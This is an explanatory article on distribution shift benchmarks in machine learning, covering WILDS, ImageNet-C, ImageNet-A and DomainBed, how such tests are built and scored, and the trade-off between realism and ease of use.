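# Distribution shift benchmarks: the trade-off between realism and ease of use

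## What is a distribution shift benchmark, and what must its designers trade off?

A distribution shift benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine learning model works on data that differ from its training data. It usually consists of a shared dataset, a task and a scoring rule, so that different research groups can compare their models. Researchers build these benchmarks because models are often used on data unlike their training data, where they can perform much worse.

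Some programs look for breast cancer in lymph nodes. A laboratory slices, stains and scans the tissue, and a classifier labels each small square of the scan, or patch, as tumour or normal. The developers have slides from a few hospitals and hope that many more will use the program. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets from fields where people use such models, tests this situation with about 456,000 patches from five hospitals. The standard model labelled 93.2% of patches correctly when they came from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but 70.3% when they came from a hospital that had supplied none. Guessing would give 50%.

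Those figures are several years old, and researchers now run the same kind of test on newer models. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested three large pretrained image models on patches from the same slide collection, leaving out one hospital at a time. It scored the models by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. A model with a high AUC at a new hospital can still have low accuracy there, because its cut-off between "tumour" and "normal" may be in the wrong place.

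A distribution, written P(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of input x and label y. In this example, x is a patch and y is "tumour" or "normal". A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the training data are drawn from and the one that applies where the model is tested or used. A domain is a group of data points from one source, here a hospital. Patches from the training hospitals are in-distribution (ID), and patches from the new hospital are out-of-distribution (OOD).

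The gap between ID and OOD accuracy can reflect more than the shift, because the new hospital's slides might be harder to read. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where plants in some regions stand closer together, making the heads harder for any model to detect. To isolate the effect of the shift, developers could train a second model on the new hospital's own slides and test both models there, but they rarely have enough labelled slides from that hospital.

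### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(x, y) factors as either P(x) times P(y | x) or P(y) times P(x | y). In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) classify the textbook types of shift by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from younger patients and now serves older ones. In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs associated with each label do not, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but causes the same symptoms. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input calls for a different label. Something similar happened with sepsis when doctors moved from a definition based on inflammation to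 one based on organ dysfunction, which changed some patients' labels even though the patients had not changed. Butler and colleagues also list a fourth type, in which P(x | y) changes but the label proportions do not, as when different imaging equipment produces different pictures of the same disease.

Real shifts seldom occur one at a time, and Butler and colleagues say that mixtures are the usual case in healthcare. The five tumour hospitals are an example. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of them share a type of scanner and the other two each use a different one. Staining also differs, and Koh and colleagues suspect that it matters most. The patients may differ too. Koh and colleagues ruled out label shift by making tumour and normal patches equally common in the training and test sets.

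Distribution shifts also differ in whether the test domains are new. Suppose each hospital d has its own distribution P_d. The training data are then a weighted mixture, q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where each weight q is one hospital's share. In domain generalization, the test data come from domains with no share in the training mixture, like the unseen hospital above. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training and only the weights change. For example, a classifier might be trained on nine slides from hospital A for every slide from hospital B, then used mostly in B. Some datasets combine the two. The satellite test images in WILDS come from later years than the training images, but from the same regions of the world.

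In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) use "subpopulation shift" for groups entirely missing from training, such as Dalmatians for a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers, but Koh and colleagues would call that domain generalization.

### Why ordinary training is vulnerable

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimization (ERM). They search for the model f that minimizes the average error on the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ penalizes the mismatch between the prediction f(xᵢ) and the correct label yᵢ. ERM is the baseline for nearly every method in this field, and the 70.3% above is an ERM result.

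A model's average accuracy can hide poor performance on some groups. Koh and colleagues also trained an ERM model to detect toxic online comments, and its overall accuracy was 92.2%. They then divided the comments by label and by the demographic group each one mentions. The model's accuracy on the worst of these groups, called worst-group accuracy, was 56.0%. Small groups contribute little to the average loss that ERM minimizes, so a model trained this way can fit them poorly.

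A model can also improve its average performance by using any pattern that predicts the label, including spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, if most of the tumour slides in a training set come from one hospital, that hospital's shade of stain becomes a predictor of cancer.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They took slides from two hospitals in each of four cancer datasets and built training sets of equal size, in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to complete. In the test slides, the two were always unrelated. Across six pathology models, accuracy fell as the link in training grew stronger. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when the link is complete, nothing in the training labels separates hospital from disease. But even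 then, two of the models still performed well on one of the breast cancer datasets, so accuracy also depends on the features a model learned in its earlier training.

Current models have access to the clue. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, examined 20 models and found robustness problems in all of them. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the work, a slide's hospital can be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, and one model called a plainly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. But a model's features can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. In their main study, on liver scans, Pritha and colleagues found that the strength of the scanner's trace in the features did not predict how well a model transferred to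 a new scanner.

### What a benchmark is made of

A benchmark consists of data, a task with its metric, and a split into training and test sets. Koh and colleagues judge the realism of each part separately.

The data are the inputs and labels, often with each point's domain recorded. The task is what the model must predict, and the metric scores the model's predictions. The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of data. WILDS includes photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and holds out some of the cameras for testing. An ERM model's accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% on the new cameras, but its macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because conservationists care about rare species.

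How the data are split into training and test sets determines whether there is a shift at all. Pritha and colleagues had 460 liver scans from three scanners, and at first they put scans from all three in both the training and test data. On one scanner, a classifier for cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) reached an AUC of 0.726. When they left that scanner out of the training data, the classifier's AUC on it was 0.171, far worse than guessing. The mixed split had hidden the cause, a processing error that blanked out the liver in 115 of the 460 scans.

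Koh and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by how their makers produce the shift:

1. Transform existing data. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection on which researchers train and test image classifiers.
2. Train on simulated data and test on real data, for example on computer-generated street scenes and then on photographs of streets.
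3. Split one dataset by an attribute. In BREEDS, some breeds of dog go into the training set and others into the test set, and the correct answer is "dog" for all of them.
4. Test on a dataset that someone collected separately, such as ImageNetV2, whose makers set out to reproduce ImageNet's own test set with new photographs.

These methods give designers different amounts of control. Designers know exactly what has changed when they blur a photograph, but not when they collect new ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that models lost 11–14% in accuracy on ImageNetV2, but that a later analysis found biases in how the dataset's makers had selected images and put the drop at 3.6% after correcting for them.

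Splitting a dataset falls somewhere in between. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how traffic will move, re-splits existing recordings. One function describes each traffic scene by a chosen attribute, and another assigns the scene to the "seen" or the "unseen" set. This requires no new data and keeps the format and quality fixed. The paper concludes that only the chosen shift varies, which seems too strong, because attributes in real data tend to be correlated. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of a designer who links age with gender by picking photographs of older women and younger men, but cannot make sure that skin tone stays even across the two groups.

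### Two kinds of suite

Researchers often group several test sets into a suite, and suites come in two main kinds. In a stress-test suite, such as ImageNet-C, the designers make or pick test sets to expose a model to chosen kinds of shift, whether or not those shifts would occur in that form in any application. An application-derived suite, such as WILDS, takes its datasets, splits and metrics from fields where people use models, and its shifts are ones that occur in those fields.

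Tests that use the same technique can still be of different kinds. BREEDS and the tumour test in WILDS both split one dataset by an attribute. But hospitals do buy software trained on other hospitals' slides, whereas the choice of breeds in BREEDS is random. Koh and colleagues describe a similar contrast with pedestrian detectors. A developer could train one only on daytime photographs and test it only at night, but any sensible developer would include night photographs from the start.

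This distinction also differs from the one between synthetic shifts, which someone makes by altering data, and natural shifts, which exist between sets of unaltered data. ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects in forms such as cartoons, embroidery, origami and tattoos. The shift is natural because nobody altered these images. But ImageNet-R is still a stress test, because ImageNet's annotators had been told to leave out paintings and drawings, and Hendrycks and colleagues looked for exactly those to see whether classifiers could cope. Conversely, a synthetic shift can be realistic. In a field where real data are scarce, developers may have to train on simulated data, and a test that goes from simulation to reality then copies what they actually do.

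### The trade-off

Designers want a benchmark to be both realistic and easy to use. A realistic benchmark has many varied shifts, data and shifts that are true to life, and a task and metric that matter to somebody. This quality is called representativeness, meaning how well the data, task, metric and shifts match those of the uses the benchmark is supposed to stand for. An easy-to-use benchmark takes few resources to run, keeps its data fixed, gives a clear score, and produces results that people can compare across models and years.

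To make benchmarks easy to use, *Devising ML Metrics*, a Center for AI Safety guide by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, recommends at least a few thousand test examples, so that a 1% improvement shows up reliably, as well as a metric the field already knows and software that works without much training. It also recommends reporting as few numbers as possible, preferably one, and avoiding frequent updates, which make results hard to compare over time. At the same time, it recommends that a benchmark be connected to a real problem and include many sources of variability. Santurkar and colleagues similarly call for variations that are realistic and also "well-defined, controllable, and easy to simulate".

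These wishes conflict partly because the owners of realistic data often cannot share them. Hendrycks and colleagues built a test from Google StreetView photographs of shopfronts, labelled with 20 types of business. The training images came from North America in 2019, and each test set changed the country, the year or the camera while holding the other two fixed. The test was realistic and unusually well controlled, and it showed that error rates roughly doubled on shops in France. But each version of the dataset could be kept for only 30 days, which limited the methods that Hendrycks and colleagues could compare. Privacy and commercial concerns also prevented the images from being made public, so other groups could not test new models on them.

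## How do stress-test suites work, and what makes a benchmark easy to use?

Designers can build a stress-test suite from little more than an existing test set and some image-editing code. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 photographs normally used to test ImageNet classifiers and wrote 15 programs that each damage a photograph in one way. Three add noise, like the grain in a picture taken in poor light. Four blur the picture, as a moving or badly focused camera would. Four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The last four alter the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the picture or compress it as a JPEG. Each program runs at five levels of severity, so each photograph has 75 damaged versions and the suite has 3.75 million images.

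### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does, so a raw average of the error rates would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare every classifier with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the percentage of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

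CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

Here is an example with invented error rates for fog:

| | Undamaged images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 24% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 300 |
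| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 72% | 82% | 91% | 95% | 400 |

The new model's corruption error for fog is 300/400, or 75%. But it was already much better than AlexNet on undamaged images, so this figure doesn't show whether fog affects it any less. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error on undamaged images before dividing. The new model's errors then add up to 300 − 5 × 24 = 180, and AlexNet's to 400 − 5 × 44 = 180. The relative corruption error is 100%, so fog reduces both models' accuracy by the same amount.

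Real models gave similar results. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%, with individual corruption errors from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. Its relative mCE was 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed over several years of better classifiers. Some designs did improve it. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on undamaged images (25.6% against 23.9%), but had a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

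The choice of baseline can affect which model ranks higher, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet gets 50% wrong on one corruption and 90% on another. Model A gets 25% and 72% wrong, and model B gets 35% and 60%. Model B has the lower average error, 47.5% against 48.5%. But model A has the lower mean corruption error, 65% against 68%, because dividing by AlexNet's error gives each percentage point more weight on the easier corruption.

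Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each one occurs. But the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, which is unlikely to match the mix of fog, noise and blur in any particular camera's images.

### Why ImageNet-C is cheap

Most of the cost of a new test set is in finding images and paying people to label them. ImageNet-C avoids both by using a program to damage existing labelled images. A photograph of a frog still shows a frog after the program adds noise, so each damaged copy keeps the original label. This works as long as the object stays recognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and at the highest severities some errors probably reflect missing information more than a weakness of the model.

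A research group also doesn't have to train anything. It downloads the images, runs a classifier it already has and counts the errors, so it can also score models that other people trained. Because severity is a setting in the code, the group can see whether a model fails in light mist or only in thick fog. The original and corrupted images in ImageNet-C show the same scenes, so any added difficulty comes from the corruption. With the tumour slides, a new hospital's patches might be harder to read in the first place.

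Because the test's code is easy to run, anyone can also apply the same 15 programs to their training images. A model trained on those images would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to do this, and to say so if they do. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and spattered mud, that do not count towards the score. They also allow other distortions in training. The rule relies on researchers' honesty, and it is harder to apply to models trained on much of the web, where blurred and compressed pictures are common.

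### The case for ease of use

Hendrycks and Woodside argue in their Center for AI Safety guide that convenience like ImageNet-C's determines whether a benchmark matters at all. They think a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one fault can cancel the rest. If a benchmark is costly to run, awkward to install or hard to interpret, researchers may ignore it even if it tests something very important. Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, so popular benchmarks become more popular.

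Hendrycks and Woodside's advice on familiar metrics, single scores and rare updates follows from this. Most people know the floor and ceiling of accuracy, but few could say what a cross-entropy loss of 1.8 means. A dozen slightly different numbers are hard to remember, although it is disputed whether a single average can adequately summarize many shifts. They also advise against having people score the answers, because human scoring is expensive and academics need ethics approval for it. They take the need for human scoring as a sign that the designers haven't worked out what good performance is.

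They also want scores to start low. If models already score 90%, researchers will assume there is little left to do, so designers should focus on the parts where current models do worst and remove the parts those models have solved.

Each of these recommendations can make a benchmark less realistic. A fixed test set becomes outdated as the world changes. A ban on human scoring rules out tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, such as writing a useful summary of a patient's notes for a doctor. Removing the solved parts means the scores no longer reflect the mix of easy and hard cases that a user would meet.

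On variety, however, Hendrycks and Woodside favour realism. They argue that a test that varies in many ways is harder to game and more likely to capture something real. They warn that generated data can look more varied than it is. Randomly setting one coefficient can produce endless examples, but it adds only one dimension of variation. They prefer data from the internet, which many different processes have produced, and would rather have handwritten maths problems than an unlimited supply of generated ones.

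By that standard, ImageNet-C has closer to 15 corruptions than 75, since the five severities of each type are one program run with different settings. ImageNet-C also departs from the advice on metrics, because its mCE is not a standard measure and has no natural upper limit. SqueezeNet, a small classifier, scored 104.4%.

### How many test examples are enough?

The few thousand examples that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend may or may not reveal a 1% improvement, depending on how researchers compare the models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the test examples as a random draw from a much larger pool, so each score is an estimate with a standard error, the typical size of its random error. For a model that is right on a proportion p of n independent examples, he gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n).

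Suppose two models both score around 80%, and each takes the test on its own sample of n examples. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/n), or √(0.32/n). By the usual 95% convention, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. For a gap of one percentage point, this gives

0.01 = 1.96 × √(0.32/n), so n = 0.32 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 12,300 examples for each model.

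If both models answer the same examples, most will be easy for both or hard for both, and only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. If these make up 5% of the examples, the difference in score per example has a variance of 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499, and the same calculation gives about 1,900 examples. In a test of that size, the models would disagree on 95 examples, and a one-point gap would mean that the better model was right on 57 of them and the other on 38.

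Testing models on the same examples reduces the number needed to compare them, and the reduction is larger the more similar the models are. If the models disagree on 10% of examples, the comparison requires about 3,800. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 32%, and sharing a test set would have no advantage.

These numbers are also minimums. If the true gap is exactly one point, random error will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need roughly twice as many examples:

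| How the models are tested | Examples for a 1-point gap to reach the threshold | Examples for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 12,300 each | 25,100 each |
| Same examples, 10% disagreement | 3,800 | 7,800 |
| Same examples, 5% disagreement | 1,900 | 3,900 |

A few thousand examples are therefore enough to compare similar models on a shared test set, but far too few if the models are tested on separate samples. This is a good reason to keep a test set fixed. It is also a reason to publish more than the single number that Hendrycks and Woodside want, because two averages don't show how often the models disagreed. Miller recommends also reporting the paired difference and its standard error.

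The simple formula for standard error assumes that examples are independent, and often they aren't. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times what the formula gives. ImageNet-C similarly has 75 versions of every photograph, but it has so many photographs that the dependence hardly matters for the average score. It matters more for the tumour patches in WILDS, because 456,000 patches from five hospitals can give a precise estimate of accuracy at those hospitals but little information about accuracy at other hospitals.

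Researchers often skip these checks. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, re-analysed a public leaderboard of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), another recent analysis found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. An error bar half its proper width makes a test look as precise as one with four times as many independent examples.

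### What a standard procedure buys

Adding test examples doesn't reduce the randomness in training. When researchers compare training methods, the results also depend on the random starting weights and on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the model learns. A group that tunes its own method more carefully than the baseline can measure an improvement even if its method is no better.

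Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that this had happened in domain generalization, where researchers were proposing new methods every year but testing them with different datasets, networks and tuning. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), therefore introduced DomainBed, software that runs every method under the same conditions. It began with seven image datasets, most of them closer to stress tests than to applications. One of them, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

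The first version compared ERM with eight specialised methods. Most of the specialised methods try to make the model rely on patterns that hold in every training domain. CORAL, for example, pushes the model's internal features to have the same averages and correlations in each domain. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains where the model makes more errors.

Every method needs a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. Developers would normally choose the ones that work best on data like the test data, but in domain generalization they have no such data. DomainBed includes three rules. Under the simplest, researchers set aside some data from each training domain and keep the model that does best on them. Under the second, they leave out each training domain in turn and keep the settings that work best on the omitted domain. The third uses data from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and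 Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, but they include it for comparison.

They gave each algorithm 20 random hyperparameter settings for every test domain and repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The accuracies below are averaged over all seven datasets, except in the last column, which shows how one specialised method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), performed on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

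| Data used to choose hyperparameters | ERM, average | Best specialised method, average | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-aside data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 51.8% |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 36.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 70.2% |

No specialised method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the rules for choosing settings. The choice of rule sometimes made a much larger difference. On Colored MNIST, where guessing gives about 50%, IRM scored 70.2% when its settings were chosen using test-domain data and 51.8% when they were not. A paper that compared the higher figure with an ERM baseline tuned without test data would have reported a large but misleading gain.

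Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) later extended the study to fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models, and again found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. They attribute ERM's strong results partly to using a larger network than some earlier papers did, which suggests that some published gains came from weak baselines.

DomainBed shows that the specialised methods' reputation was not justified under fair tuning, but it does not show that they cannot work. Three repetitions give little power to detect small gains. Most of the methods also reduce to ERM when the penalty they add to the ordinary training objective is set to zero. Tuning on data from the training domains, where the penalty may not help, can therefore push a method back towards ERM.

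A common procedure still matters because a new method's apparent gain can depend on which baseline score is used. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% for ERM on PACS and 86.4% for SAGM, the best of the newer methods it lists, which is a gain of 2.6 points. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.7% from ERM on the same dataset in 2020, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. The two ERM figures may come from different settings, so neither is necessarily wrong. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids the problem by rerunning DomainBed's ERM instead of copying scores from other papers.

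However, the full procedure takes so much time and computing power that *Moment Alignment* (2025) tried only 5 settings per algorithm instead of the recommended 20. The paper defends this as fair because every algorithm had the same limit, but a method with more settings to tune probably loses more from a short search. It also reports its main results with the test-domain rule, arguing that no sensible developer would deploy a model without checking it on a little data from the new domain. That is a reasonable point about practice, but because papers can make different choices about search and selection, their DomainBed scores may not be comparable.

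Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also had doubts about realism. They pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities as better tests.

### The cost of low starting scores

ImageNet-A is an extreme example of following the advice to start with low scores. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs of 200 kinds of object from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other websites, and kept only those that ResNet-50 misclassified, a method called adversarial filtering. The images are unaltered, so the shift is natural, but selecting for the model's errors makes the dataset a stress test.

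The researchers filtered the photographs by running two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and picked clear images by hand. For example, they began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of those. The full dataset has 7,500 images.

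The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of these images correctly. A freshly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2%, although ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same objects. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, also got 2.2%, so the two networks must share many weaknesses. DeiT-base, a newer model with a quite different design, reached 28.2%.

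In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted ImageNet-A scores against ImageNet accuracy for a large collection of models and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that weren't filtered like ImageNet-A, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but better models closed the gap slowly.

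The filter helps explain the bend. An image gets into the set because one model, ResNet-50, fails on it, and some of those failures are specific to that model. A second model that made unrelated mistakes would do about as well on the filtered images as on the unfiltered ones. Real models share many mistakes, so they do worse on the filtered images, but the less a model resembles ResNet-50, the easier the set is for it. A rise from 2% to 28% therefore reflects both real progress and differences from ResNet-50. The low starting score also doesn't indicate error rates in use, because the researchers threw away nearly all the photographs that a user might have taken.

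The same thing has happened with text. Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning, also used adversarial filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later, according to Taori and colleagues, a new language model called BERT scored 86%.

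## How are application-derived suites built, and what does realism cost?

Designers of an application-derived suite usually start with data that specialists collected for their own work. Ecologists, pathologists and crop scientists were already dealing with distribution shifts before WILDS, but outsiders often found their datasets awkward to use. In 2020, Koh and colleagues wrote that machine learning researchers had instead favoured shifts that were easy to control and share, "at the cost of realism and diversity". For WILDS, they worked with the specialists to choose and adapt seven datasets, and had ten by 2021. The tasks include identifying tumours, wildlife and toxic comments, finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, estimating a region's wealth from satellite images and suggesting the next piece of a computer program.

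### What makes a benchmark realistic

Koh and colleagues treat realism as a matter of degree. Data are realistic if a developer could plausibly have them in the real application. Images from the newest scanners are realistic for a well-equipped hospital but not for a clinic with older machines. Realism also depends on the records that come with the data, such as which hospital each slide came from.

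A task is realistic if someone needs it done, and a metric is realistic if a better score means more success at that task. Conservationists often want to know how many animals of each species live in an area. To estimate this from camera photographs, a program must recognise when two pictures show the same animal. WILDS uses the simpler task of naming the species in each photograph. Ecologists find that useful too, but a model could name every species correctly and still be unable to tell ten impala from one impala photographed ten times.

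A split is realistic if training and test data could differ in the same way in practice. The day-to-night pedestrian test has an unrealistic split, even though its photographs and task could both be realistic.

Designers can often split the same data in several ways, and Koh and colleagues choose the split that fits the application. New customers keep joining a shopping site, so WILDS tests a product-review model on reviewers who are not in the training data. A toxicity classifier's training data already include comments about every demographic group, though too few about some, so WILDS measures accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst instead of leaving a group out of training.

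The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, has a realistic split, but Koh and colleagues simplified other parts to make it easier to use. The original slides measure about 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, and the original challenge was to determine the stage of a patient's cancer from all of their slides. The WILDS version has patches 96 pixels wide, at a quarter of the full resolution, and half of them contain tumour.

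Because tumour and normal patches are evenly balanced, plain accuracy is a reasonable metric, but it doesn't show how often a model's tumour flags would be right where tumours are rare. Suppose a model is right on 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. On balanced data, 90% of the patches it flags are tumours. If only 1% of patches contained tumour, it would flag 0.9% of all patches correctly and 9.9% wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

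Other datasets have similar simplifications. For wildlife cameras, WILDS leaves out two aids that a conservation group would have no reason to avoid. The cameras take pictures in bursts, and combining the predictions for a burst can improve accuracy, but WILDS scores each picture separately. Koh and colleagues also left a widely available animal detector out of their baseline, because its training data are not public and other groups could not have run controlled experiments with it.

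### Choosing the shifts

A dataset had to meet three conditions to enter WILDS. Its shift had to cause a large drop in a standard model's performance, its split and metric had to come from a real use, and its training data had to contain something a method could use to cope with the shift, which Koh and colleagues call "potential leverage". In practice, the third condition means having several training domains and a record of which one each example came from. A model trained on one hospital's slides, for example, has little chance to learn that stains vary between hospitals. The wildlife data have over 200 training cameras, and the molecule data have more than 40,000 training groups of similar structures.

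The first condition makes the second harder to meet, because many realistic shifts do little harm. Koh and colleagues trained models to recognise the kinds of object in images from BDD100K, a large public dataset of driving scenes. They found no substantial drop in performance when they changed the drivers, weather, time or location. They also tested models on later Yelp and Amazon reviews, on Yelp reviews from new users, and on Amazon reviews from other product categories. Many of these shifts caused only modest drops. Koh and colleagues left all of these driving and review shifts out of their benchmark.

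WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts harm performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop and described only examples of those they rejected. Similarly, they chose the test hospital in Camelyon17 because its patches looked the most distinctive. These choices make sense for developing methods, since a dataset without a drop leaves nothing to fix. But someone who wants to know how much accuracy a model typically loses at a new hospital would probably get an overestimate.

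Whether a shift lowers performance also depends on the task. Other researchers found drops on BDD100K when models had to locate or outline objects, and Koh and colleagues suspect that the same shift causes larger drops on harder tasks.

The third condition excludes shifts that may be too hard. The task in ENCODE, a genomics dataset, is to predict where a protein attaches to DNA in a new type of cell. For one protein, a model's average precision, which rewards ranking true binding sites above other places, was 68.3 on familiar cell types and 45.0 on liver cells. This was a large drop on a real scientific problem, but Koh and colleagues left the dataset out because they could not train a model that did well on all the cell types, even with data from all of them. For this protein, training runs that scored higher on the validation cells tended to score lower on the liver cells, so developers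 would have had no good way to choose a model.

Many shifts in medicine have the same problem, because when doctors abruptly change a procedure or the definition of a disease, earlier data may contain nothing that would teach a model to handle the change. WILDS also leaves out feedback loops, in which a model's own output changes the data, as when fraudsters adapt to a fraud detector. The suite therefore consists of shifts that are harmful but that a better method might plausibly overcome.

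### Measuring the drop

Because the test domains may simply be harder than the training domains, the ID score should ideally come from the same test data as the OOD score. Labelled examples from the test domains are usually too scarce for this, so Koh and colleagues describe five ways to get an ID score, some of them compromises:

| Comparison | How researchers get the ID score | Same test data as for the OOD score? | Main drawback |
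|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train a new model on other data from the test domains | Yes | Needs as many labelled examples from the test domains as the original training set has |
| Mixed-to-test | Put some test-domain data into the training set and test on the rest | Yes | Still needs labels from the test domains, and may give too low an ID score |
| Train-to-train | Test the original model on set-aside data from the training domains | No | The test domains may be harder |
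| Average | Use the average over all groups, where the OOD score is for the worst group | No | Some groups may be harder |
| Random split | Shuffle all the data, then split them and train a new model | No | The two test sets may differ in difficulty |

Koh and colleagues could not use test-to-test for any of the ten datasets, because most of the data are in the training domains. They did use it on a dataset of New York police street stops that they rejected. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom officers suspected of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians the model flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the White pedestrians it flagged. If the model had fit Black pedestrians badly for lack of data, training only on stops of Black pedestrians should have raised their figure, but it was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues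 concluded that distribution shift was not the cause, and suggested that biased policing had made the data noisier for some groups.

For wheat, the measured drop in accuracy roughly halves when the comparison is with a model that was also trained on images from the test regions. A model trained on European fields had an accuracy of 77.1% on other images from those fields and 51.2% on fields in North America and Australia, a gap of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then moved some images from the test regions into the training set and trained a second model. On the remaining test images, the second model scored 63.3% and the original one 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. Much of the first gap may therefore have arisen because the fields in the test regions are harder. The smaller gap could slightly underestimate the effect of the shift, though, because the second model had to fit both sets of regions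 at once.

A train-to-train comparison is less of a problem when designers assign many domains at random, as with the 323 wildlife cameras, because neither set should then be much harder than the other. The main Camelyon17 result is also a train-to-train comparison, but it has only three training hospitals, and Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked different. As a check, they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This suggests that the shift accounts for at least 11.9 points of the 22.9-point drop, and probably more, since one slide is a small sample of a hospital.

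The size of the drop also depends on how researchers tune the model. Koh and colleagues got the headline figures of 93.2% and 70.3% by choosing the settings and when to stop training based on accuracy at a fourth hospital, which served as a validation set. When they used held-out patches from the training hospitals instead, the scores were 98.7% and 65.8%, so the drop grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points on the same test data.

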